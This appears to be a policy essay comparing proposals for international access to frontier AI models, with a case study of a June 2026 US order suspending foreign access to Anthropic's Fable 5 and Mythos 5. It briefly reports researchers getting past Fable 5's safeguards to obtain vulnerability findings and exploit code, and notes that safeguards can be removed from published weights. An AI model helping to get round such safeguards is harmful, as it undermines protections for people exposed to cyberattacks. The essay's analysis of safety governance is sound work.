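Ho and colleagues are not confident that the Collaborative would do much for development. They think people need much more than access, including education, infrastructure and local businesses that can turn a model into something useful. Providing all this would take substantial resources, and they think it unclear whether the money would do more good here than in other development programmes. The UN Advisory Body's survey later gave their doubts some support, since lack of access to existing models came well down its list of obstacles.

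Researchers are more promising users because they already have the skills. Ho and colleagues discuss their needs under a separate proposal, an international AI Safety Project that would obtain models by agreement with developers. Hosted access is enough for testing how a model behaves. Interpretability research needs the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. A developer could therefore give outside scientists the weights of an older model and let them test the current one through its servers, which would expose fewer of the developer's secrets than sharing the newest weights.

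### The Oxford framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what countries in the "Global Majority" (roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) need in place before they can use AI.

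The framework is meant for deliberate sharing, not for whatever reaches a country through the market. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) had drawn the same distinction earlier. One proposal for deliberate sharing came out of a workshop at the Oxford Martin School. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an AI Public Infrastructure Initiative that would make data sets, models and the interfaces to them widely available. The proposal draws on India's Unified Payments Interface, which lets people send money between accounts at different banks. A payment system is an attractive precedent because many companies can build on it, but a general-purpose AI model carries much more risk, since someone might use it to design a pathogen.

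Adan and colleagues are right to put non-proliferation inside the scheme instead of leaving it to someone else. But the second and third pillars will often apply to the same model, such as one that finds flaws in a hospital's software. Somebody has to decide which pillar takes priority for each model and each user, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made that decision for the whole world.

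### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order about both models. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The Commerce Department sent the order in a letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), though some reports attributed it to the White House or to President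 Trump.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), though it did not formally ban anything. American export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a Canadian with a green card could in principle have kept access without a licence, while a hospital in Toronto would have needed one.

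Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. So it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It left its older models running.

#### Why the department acted

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

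Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. But foreign users could not judge, because the letter gave no details of the danger.

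#### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations at first, while Anthropic worked with the government to readmit its other partners, including the foreign ones.

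The model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had worked on with the US government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Programmers in other countries, such as Kenya, now had to work with a stricter filter that Anthropic and the US government had settled between themselves. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

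#### Whether a model's answer is an export

The legal basis for the order matters for every scheme that would buy other countries access to American models. If sending a model's answer abroad counts as an export, the Commerce Department could require a licence for each country that the Frontier AI Collaborative served from an American data centre.

Until June, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls so long as the customer received no underlying technology or source code, a position it set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department regulate such use, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the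 models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual reason to worry about those services, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner in every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes hosted use from possession of the weights. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, but not the weights, design or source code. Handing over the weights probably would be a release of technology. The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on disclosure to foreigners inside the United States don't cover finished programs. This is a good argument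 about the present rules, but a government that feared distillation could try to change them.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had also raised questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The ban was withdrawn a week after the lawsuit was filed, but this did not settle whether the department could impose another.

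### The "trusted partners" plan

The G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. The host, President Emmanuel Macron, urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). In talks with Lutnick around the opening dinner, several delegations explored the more limited idea of exempting a small number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

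One of the diplomats said that the partners could be countries or companies. If France qualified as a country, its government might choose which French users got access. If companies qualified one by one, a French bank could have the model while the French cybersecurity agency did not, and Washington would in effect be choosing among French firms.

The clearest use was cyber defence. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, says that wider access would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China. Before the order, Anthropic had already given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, communications, power and water, so that they could scan their systems for weaknesses. No European bank had received it, though, and the EU was still asking for access to study it. The plan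 would therefore have restored part of an existing programme, but with both a government and the company choosing the members.

That government would have been the American one, because the G7 coordinates policy but has no formal powers, and only Washington could exempt anyone from an American order. Kessler said that letters like the one to Anthropic do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. If the Commerce Department could also end an exemption by letter, a partner's access would depend on a single department. A treaty would offer more protection, but the accounts of the talks mention neither a treaty nor a right of appeal.

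The summit did not adopt the plan. The leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen said it was in the common interest for people and companies to be able to use the best models safely (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). At a lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Nothing binding came of this either, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

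In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the phrase "trusted partners" but used it more narrowly. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, while power companies in France had to wait. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It described the restriction as a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the government's request.

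Only the staged release took effect, arranged between Washington and each company. As a plan for allies, the idea seems to have gone no further after June. It was originally meant to provide a way around the ban, but the ban was gone by the end of that month, and allies were left without any promise about any future ban.

### China's offer

On the last day of the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that his country was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes this alongside a Chinese offer of cheap or free models. The timing favoured China because the United States had cut off even its allies five days earlier.

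Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, and in June 2026 China was still setting it up. Wang's invitation was open to everyone, with no equivalent of the "trusted partner" test. But such an organisation also needs a rule for voting, a budget and some way to resolve disputes between China and the other members. Whether it shares control or only publicises Chinese technology will depend on those arrangements.

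China's organisation would also need to offer its members something besides access to models, such as training, chips or a voice in setting standards, if it wanted membership to matter. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every country can download them, whether or not it has joined an organisation or promised to regulate AI. The Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed could use access as a reward because it would be able to refuse it.

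"Cheap or free" access can also mean either open-weight models or hosted services. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, and nobody in China can switch off a copy running in another country. The same companies also sell hosted access at low prices, but a government that used it would depend on China much as Anthropic's customers had depended on the United States.

### Hosted and downloaded models as instruments of policy

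The American and Chinese approaches give the supplying state different kinds of influence.

| | American hosted models | "Trusted partners" plan | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use them | Customers whom the company accepts and the government does not bar | Countries or companies that Washington exempts | Anyone able to download and run them |
| What the user holds | An account | An account | A copy of the weights |
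| What the user must provide | An internet connection and fees | The same, plus whatever the exemption requires | Chips, electricity and skilled staff, or a cloud provider |
| What the supplier can do later | Monitor, alter or end the service | The same, or end the exemption | Withhold the next model |
| Position in mid-2026 | Fable 5 back worldwide; Mythos 5 for approved organisations | Discussed at the G7, not adopted | Models available; the organisation still being set up |

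A state that supplies hosted access has lasting influence because it can threaten to end the service at any time. The order of 12 June showed how fast this can happen. It was justified by the danger from a few countries' intelligence services, but it cut off hospitals, allied governments and Americans because the company could not tell its users apart quickly enough. Companies can build better identity checks, which would make a future cut-off less damaging to bystanders but would also make it easier for Washington to cut off a single country.

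But using the power weakens it, because after June any government that relied on an American model had a reason to keep an alternative ready. Preparing one takes more work than it may seem, since ministries often buy software that sends requests to a model in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace all such connections, including those in sales tools and automated workflows, and to check a substitute model before moving work to it. A government could do the same and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve. It would be less capable than the hosted model, but it would let essential services continue during an 18-day suspension.

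Open models also limit what a cut-off can achieve. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could still have found the same vulnerabilities with Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. An American order can deny foreigners only the abilities they can't get from models outside American control. Unless open models fall further behind than Abecassis and colleagues estimate, each American model provides this leverage for at most about a year, so a state can keep its influence only by staying ahead.

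When a company in China publishes a model, China gives up the power to withdraw it. In return, China may gain users who build their software around Chinese models, and the goodwill of governments that dislike depending on the United States. But neither China nor the company can repair a fault in copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, when Anthropic changed its classifier, every Fable 5 user got the new version at once.

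A downloaded model does not make its owner fully independent either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5,

or 13 chips, before it can answer a single question, and many more to serve a whole country. American export controls clearly do reach chips. A state that took its model from China and its hardware from the United States could keep running what it had, but either supplier could slow its next step.

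#### A reserve that no single state controls

Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as one precedent. It holds a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, for example because of a political dispute. They do not work out an AI version, but the Collaborative could keep a copy of a model's weights in a neutral country and offer hosted access from there. It could still monitor for misuse and close accounts, but the developer's government could not end everyone's access with a single order.

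This would deal with the main weakness of hosted access, but only if the developer's government agreed to it in advance. The company would have to send the weights abroad, and American export law probably covers weights even if it does not cover a model's answers. By agreeing, the US government would give up the power it had just used. Reactor fuel also still works after years in storage, whereas a model in the reserve would soon fall behind the ones that attackers and competitors use unless someone replaced it.

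### Public models are not the frontier

Leading companies also keep stronger models for internal use, so a country with access to every model on sale still lacks access to the frontier. Release takes time even when a company intends to sell a model. Anthropic promised in June that American officials would test its most significant new models before their public release. Foreign governments have no such assurance, although Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

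Access to a released model can be partial too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but a Fable 5 user who asks for help with a suspicious-looking security task gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a foreign power company cannot get the abilities it most needs for its defence just by paying for a subscription.

A body like the Collaborative would have to specify in its contracts whether "the best available model" means the best on public sale, the best that any American customer could use, or the best the company had. Companies would probably agree to share the models they sell publicly. They could reasonably refuse to share their best internal models, because these may not have passed safety tests and are used to build the next ones. The second definition would let a foreign hospital or grid operator apply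 on the same terms as an American one, but after June no company could promise that without its government's consent.

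## Which countries and which researchers would be let in

The proposals differ first on whom to admit, because they are based on different ideas of who deserves access and who can safely have it. All of them need a way to choose among governments, and most also need a way to choose among the people who work under those governments.

### Choosing countries

The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, the partnership of middle powers and Forethought's AGI project would all begin with a founding alliance. Governments that already trust one another can share sensitive work sooner. But this trust is based on how each government has behaved so far, and in June 2026 the United States cut off even its European allies from an American model.

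MAGIC would admit any state that accepts its ban on large training runs, and Ho and colleagues suggest that members of their Collaborative might have to join a safety regime. Rivals could meet such conditions, which depend on a state's conduct rather than its alliances. But the countries whose promise not to train frontier models matters most also have the most reason to withhold it, because they would give up more. China would lose part of an industry, whereas Malawi would lose almost nothing.

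The UN fund would choose countries by need, and it is the only proposal under which a country would qualify by being poor. The "trusted partners" plan from the G7 summit would leave the choice to the supplier's government, with no fixed standard for applicants to meet. That government could consider each model and each country separately and act within hours.

### Choosing people

CERN's committee judges only scientific merit, and a dangerous project can be excellent science. The UN bodies would favour projects whose purpose is in the public interest, but applicants describe that purpose themselves.

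MAGIC and the upper tier of the European laboratory would rely on security checks on individuals. These work best for citizens of countries whose police and intelligence services share records with the investigators, and it may be impossible to clear an honest scientist from anywhere else. The American order of June 2026 used nationality instead, which is the quickest test but the least informative about any individual.

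Mehdi Snene, a UN adviser, told CGAIG that the UN's capacity network brings together centres that member states have nominated. HIIG (2026), a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reports that it became the network's first German member after Germany's foreign ministry nominated it. Nomination respects each government's authority over its own institutions, but a good laboratory cannot get in by its own efforts if its ministry dislikes it or never nominates anyone.

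### The rules side by side

"No rule" in the table marks a question that a proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Who admits states | Who admits researchers | What an admitted user receives | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Founders and full members, each by supermajority | Programme directors; no rule on who does security checks | Non-sensitive research and released models; sensitive work almost only for in-house staff | No rule |
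| Partnership of middle powers | No rule | No rule | No rule; founders would choose between licences, hosting and publication | No rule |
| CAIRNE's centre | No rule, except that founders be "like-minded" | No rule | A research stay at the centre | No rule |
| MAGIC | Open to any state that accepts the ban | No rule on who selects, only four criteria | Vetted results; remote compute in some versions | No rule |
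| Forethought's project | Nine named founders; others buy shares; members judge whether outsiders are in good standing | Probably the companies that do the work | For outsiders, paid hosted access to chosen models | No rule |
| UN capacity network | Governments nominate centres | No rule | Courses first; shared compute and data later | No rule |
| UN fund | A steering committee, with priority for the least prepared countries | Panels judge proposals; no rule on individual users | Money, compute and training | No rule |
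| Frontier AI Collaborative | No rule; members might have to join a safety regime | No rule | Hosted or specially adapted models | No rule |
| "Trusted partners" plan | The US government | The company and the US government, perhaps with the partner's government | An account | No rule |

The most surprising part of the table is the empty last column, on appeals. CIGI's framework convention comes closest to offering one, with a separate body for settling disputes. A government might use that body, but a rejected researcher probably could not. Appeals matter more here than in ordinary research funding, because someone who fails to get a grant can try another funder, while the most capable model may have only one owner. Appeals would also be awkward to hear, since the examiners might have relied on secret intelligence or rejected a request because it touched a danger they did not want to describe.

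The European laboratory has the most developed procedure for starting a project. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that it usually begin with an open call. A prospective programme director would then spend three months defending the plan before a panel of independent experts. The laboratory's leaders would place an approved programme in the upper or lower security tier, depending on how sensitive the work was. They would do this before the director recruited most of the staff, which is sensible because it would spare people on harmless projects a background check. But the procedure covers whole programmes that last five to seven years, so a scientist with a single question for the model would have no obvious way to submit it.

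### Two applicants from Malawi

An agronomist at a university in Malawi, a low-income country, might want to adapt an open language model to answer farmers' questions in Chichewa. A virologist at the same university might want a frontier model's help in predicting which mutations would make a virus spread more easily, so that vaccine makers can prepare for them. An attacker could use the same predictions to design a more contagious virus.

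| Proposal | The agronomist | The virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Accepted in effect, since she can download its early models | Almost certainly refused; work this sensitive stays in-house |
| Partnership of middle powers | No rule | No rule |
| CAIRNE's centre | No rule | No rule |
| MAGIC | Accepted; her project is far below the compute limit | Refused the model; might receive vetted results |
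| Forethought's project | Accepted as a paying customer, if Malawi is in good standing | No rule on dangerous biology |
| UN network and fund | Accepted in principle; no way to apply yet | Eligible, but they have no frontier model to offer |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Accepted; hers is the kind of neglected need it would serve | No rule |
| "Trusted partners" plan | Refused unless Washington exempts Malawi | Refused unless Washington exempts Malawi |

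None of the proposals gives a safety reason to refuse the agronomist. Those that would exclude her would do so because of her country. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model would take her about 290 hours on one H100 chip, which almost any scheme could spare. MAGIC would also allow this work because it needs so little computing power, but its ban would stop companies from publishing new large models, so in later years she could adapt only old models or whatever the consortium chose to release.

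The UN scheme suits her well. She lacks chips, data and training, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wanted to supply, and selection by need would give Malawi high priority. But she still has nowhere to apply. No Malawian institution signed the network's framework at the launch, so she might have to approach a centre in Kenya or Ethiopia. The network may eventually give her something to apply for. Fudan University says its AI governance centre has put forward ideas for a charter and an inventory of the network's resources.

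The virologist passes the UN's test just as easily, because the test is based on his country, but passing does little to help him. He already has the scientific training and lacks access to a company's proprietary model. The network could lend him chips and help him run an open model, but he can download one without anyone's approval, and if it isn't good enough for his work, the UN has nothing better to offer. A company could donate hosted access, but probably not for virus research while the UN has no plan for vetting users.

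Under MAGIC, the virologist might never use the model himself, and the consortium's own scientists might run his question and send back the result. This works for a new drug, which the consortium can check and then give away, but it works badly for his question because the answer itself is dangerous. The consortium could instead send Malawi a finished vaccine design. The country would be better protected, but its virologist would learn nothing that would help him with the next outbreak. That protection may be all that matters to the people who would otherwise have died, but this is a poor sort of sharing for a government that wants scientists of its own.

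Under Forethought's plan, and probably under the Collaborative, a researcher would send questions to a hosted model, and a filter would determine whether the model answered. The filter would therefore control who had access in practice. Unless vetted users were exempt, it would treat the researcher like any anonymous customer, however good the reasons for asking.

### How EuroHPC allocates computing time

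No international body has yet had to decide who may use a frontier model, but several already decide who may use supercomputers that countries own jointly. EuroHPC, the EU body for shared supercomputers, has the largest record of such decisions. Since December 2021 it has awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 per project, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one machine within a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's 7,869 GPU nodes hold 30,324 chips, about four each. The awards cover every field of science, not just AI.

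EuroHPC has separate access modes for AI. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 25% of EuroHPC's share of the supercomputers' time for AI in science and up to 30% for companies' AI projects. The hours in the table come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), slides by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Access mode | Intended users | Allocation | Time to a decision |
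|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node hours over six months | About a month after a cut-off date |
| Playground | Small companies and beginners | 5,000 GPU hours over one to three months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small companies with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours over one to three months | 4 working days |
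| Large Scale | Companies with large models | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours over three to twelve months | Two weeks after a cut-off date |

The computing time is free for scientists and small companies. In return, users acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, take part in events and write a final report.

#### Who may apply

Researchers are eligible, whatever their citizenship, if their institution or company is in an EU country or in one that has joined certain EU programmes. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists 44 eligible countries and territories for the older machines, including Armenia, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Tunisia is the only one in Africa. Under the access policy, countries that have joined newer EU programmes are also eligible, so the list may be longer for newer machines.

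Both Malawian applicants would be rejected before anyone read their proposals, because eligibility would depend on where they work. They could apply on the same terms as colleagues in Paris if they took jobs at a university in Tunis, while a Parisian who moved to their university in Malawi would lose eligibility. This is almost the reverse of the American order, which applied to foreigners wherever they worked.

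If the agronomist took a job in Tunis, she would face a new problem because the science mode's smallest allocation, about 77,000 GPU hours, is more than 250 times what she needs. The Playground would be the right size, but it serves companies. She could try one of EuroHPC's general modes for developing code, which offer small fixed amounts within two weeks of a cut-off date. In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) had already urged EuroHPC to lower the minimum for AI projects so that more researchers could work on trustworthy AI.

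Other regions get separate arrangements. *Europe and Latin America strengthen digital ties with High-Performance Computing and AI* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes a two-year supercomputing network that EuroHPC began in August 2026 with Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay. The network is meant to reduce uneven access to computing and close gaps in skills. None of these seven countries is low-income, though more countries may join later.

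The test may also become stricter as the machines become more powerful. Draft rules for the gigafactories, reproduced by EU Monitor, provide for agreements with individual non-EU countries that set the terms of access for companies controlled by owners there. Access for a Munich company with American owners could then depend on what the EU had agreed with the United States. Unlike the ordinary access modes, which are based on a company's location, this clause is based on who controls the company, which is closer to what a frontier laboratory would want to know.

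#### How EuroHPC judges proposals

Experts review applications to the science mode for excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the work plan, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Those that pass receive time in the order they arrived, so an outstanding proposal could lose out to an adequate one submitted earlier. Under an earlier AI mode, for example, each criterion carried up to five points, and a proposal needed at least three on each and ten in total to pass (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

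EU-funded research projects skip the evaluation and get priority, presumably because other reviewers have already approved them. In the Playground, staff check only whether an applicant is eligible and whether the job suits the machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*.

These rules are quick to apply and easy to understand, and they are probably right for ordinary computing. But none of the three scientific criteria measures danger. The virologist in Tunis would score higher the more likely his predictions were to be correct.

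Even the largest award is well short of frontier scale. At the H100's speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 2.4 million GPU hours come to

2.4 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That would be more than three times MAGIC's limit, but only about half the compute used to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and less than 0.5% of the level at which Forethought would require permission. Many of EuroHPC's present chips are slower than the H100, so the real total would often be lower. Bas and Acelas reached the same conclusion in 2024 for different reasons. They argued that companies had far larger clusters, that no single firm would get enough of EuroHPC's time, and that Europe's leading developers had already found compute elsewhere. They still saw the AI factories as a good place to test what a CERN for AI might look like, which seems right for its admission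 rules.

### ICAIN and the Swiss model of partnership

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) comes closer to the agronomist's case. Its founders are the Swiss foreign ministry, the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss and Finnish national supercomputing centres (CSCS and CSC), the European research network ELLIS, and Data Science Africa. When they launched it in January 2024, they still had to write its governance rules and secure its funding, according to ETH Zurich (2024).

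CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network* describes three kinds of pilot project from 2024:

- better weather prediction for sustainable farming in Africa
- smartphone tools that detect plant diseases early
- ethical AI models for humanitarian work

Data Science Africa helped to found the network and leads part of its work, a pilot meant to help farming withstand climate change. This is a larger role than most of the proposals offer any African institution. A partner like this might be more useful to the Malawian agronomist than a formal right to apply, since it could help her frame a project as well as find a machine to run it on.

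It is harder to establish how much ICAIN has delivered. CSC gives no figure for compute and still describes full operation by early 2025 as a plan. The pilots show that European computing centres and African researchers can agree on worthwhile projects. But without a count of computing hours or refused applicants, the pilots don't indicate how such a network would cope with many more applicants.

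The Swiss AI Initiative, a separate programme, does publish how much computing time it offers. Its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* offers 10–20 million GPU hours for 2026 and invites researchers from "Europe and beyond". Ten million hours would be enough for about 34,000 jobs the size of the agronomist's. But according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, each team needs at least one key member from the group of federal institutes that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL, or from any Swiss academic institution if the grant is small, so researchers elsewhere need a partner at one of these institutions.

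Requiring a local partner would be useful if the resource were a dangerous model, because the partner vouches for the newcomer, answers questions and has a reputation to lose. But the requirement also favours people who already have connections. A scheme that relied on partners would have to help other applicants find them, or it would mostly admit people its members already knew, such as former students.

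### From computing time to a dangerous model

Expiry dates like EuroHPC's would work well for access to frontier models. A EuroHPC science allocation ends after six months, and the user has to apply again. If hosted access to a model worked the same way, the owner could review each user regularly without accusing anyone. Each renewal would also give an honest user a date by which to expect an answer, which Anthropic's foreign customers did not have in June 2026.

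A first-come, first-served queue would carry over less well to frontier AI. It is fair enough when most good proposals get a place. If a laboratory could meet only a fraction of the requests for its best model, a queue would favor institutions with staff to write applications quickly, and Malawi has few of these. The laboratory would have to rank projects, and someone would have to decide whether vaccine research comes before crop advice. EuroHPC largely avoids that choice by giving science and industry separate shares of its computing time.

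EuroHPC's record also can't show how people behave when a refusal has serious consequences. A company that EuroHPC turns down can rent chips from a commercial cloud, but a virologist who is refused the only model that can answer his question has no alternative, and his government may see the refusal as a judgment on the whole country.

The publication rules of existing bodies could be the most misleading ones to copy. EuroHPC expects its users to help spread their results. ICAIN goes further by requiring projects to make their results public and to be open about models and training data, according to Electronic Specifier's *Supercomputers support UN SDGs and global sustainability*. Such a requirement would work well for the agronomist, because the next team could build on her Chichewa model, but it would also force the virologist to publish his list of mutations.

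## Whether the proposals would prevent misuse

The proposals are as far apart on safety as on membership, partly because they have different culprits in mind. Sharing a frontier system could lead to harm in at least four ways:

- A researcher whom the project admitted misuses the system.
- A member government uses it for repression, sabotage or weapons.
- Someone steals the model's weights.
- The project publishes a result or a model that helps outsiders do harm.

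A safeguard against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. A background check on the Malawian virologist cannot stop his government from ordering him to work on a weapon, and guarding a data centre well does not prevent misuse if the laboratory publishes the model's weights.

### The conflict between access and containment

Ho and colleagues described the basic difficulty with their own proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative. To achieve anything, the Collaborative must either spread the benefits of advanced AI widely or give the technology to a broad coalition. If the most powerful systems are general-purpose, a model that helps a clinic can also help an attacker. If they are also easy to copy, the Collaborative cannot restrict them to the people it admitted. A rival could imitate a widely available model through distillation, or a thief could copy the weights from the computers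 that run it.

A system used for defence could still be misused. Ho and colleagues expect that an AI able to protect the world from other dangerous AI would be built from a highly capable general model, whose code and weights would be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. They conclude that the Collaborative is viable only if it can balance powerful technology with containment, and they leave open whether it can.

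Their argument is weaker if an owner can separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. Anthropic tries to do this with Fable and Mythos, two forms of one model, with more safeguards on Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 version scored 74.6% as Fable and 75.3% as Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents. The gap is small, so the safeguards seem to hinder most scientists very little.

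The separation fails when the same answer could be both helpful and harmful. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The conflict that Ho and colleagues describe is therefore narrower than it first appears, but it still affects the virologist's work.

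The separation also lasts only as long as the owner runs the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found that no known method reliably prevented people with the weights from removing the safeguards. A safety test of a model with its safeguards in place may therefore reveal little about what people can do once the weights are published. The argument of Ho and colleagues is strong against handing out weights, but its strength against hosted access depends mainly on how well the owner can prevent imitation and theft.

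### One guarded site and better defences

Supporters of a joint project can reply that keeping AI unshared doesn't contain it either, since thieves can pick the least secure of several companies. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one company loses a model is

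1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Replacing all five with a single facility would be an improvement if the new facility's own risk stayed below 23%. A site that many governments protect should be able to achieve this, even though having staff from many countries would give more intelligence services someone to recruit.

But the reply works only for a monopoly such as MAGIC. The European laboratory and the partnership of middle powers would operate alongside the existing companies. If either built a frontier model and guarded it as well as the companies guard theirs, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Supporters of these two proposals need a different argument, for instance that a public laboratory would set a standard that companies would then have to meet.

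The other reply is that sharing would give defenders, such as the Collaborative's experts, a head start. Ho and colleagues think this would be especially useful if training became cheap enough for many people to build dangerous models, because containment would then have failed.

Seger and colleagues explain why publishing a model is a poor way to provide that head start. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for flaws and somebody fixes them. With a highly capable AI model, attackers learn about more weaknesses and research into fixes is slow. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and an attacker would keep the faulty one. These are not objections to giving selected defenders early access through a hosted service, as Anthropic already does through Project Glasswing, which it has extended to about 150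 more organisations. An international body could do the same for hospitals and power companies that no American company would think of inviting.

### The safeguards side by side

"None" in the table marks a danger for which a proposal has no specific safeguard.

| Proposal | Misuse by a researcher | Misuse by a member government | Theft of weights | Harmful publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | In-house teams for sensitive work; possible clearances | Suspension or expulsion | Security tiers; checks on staff | Release in three stages, by risk |
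| Partnership of middle powers | None | None | As little computing as possible outside member states | None |
| CAIRNE's centre | None | None | None | None |
| MAGIC | Security checks, separate compartments, prison for leaks | No chips for states that break the training ban; little access to models at first | One isolated, heavily guarded site | Vetting of all results, even for members |
| Forethought's project | None specified for outside users | Founders must agree to unlock the weights; kill switches | Encrypted weights, split among founders | Two-thirds vote to release weights |
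| UN network and fund | Testing tools for honest users; no checks on others | None | Little to steal, since models are mostly open | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Monitoring, if access is hosted | Exclusion of states likely to use AI non-peacefully; perhaps a safety regime | Limits on moving weights | None |
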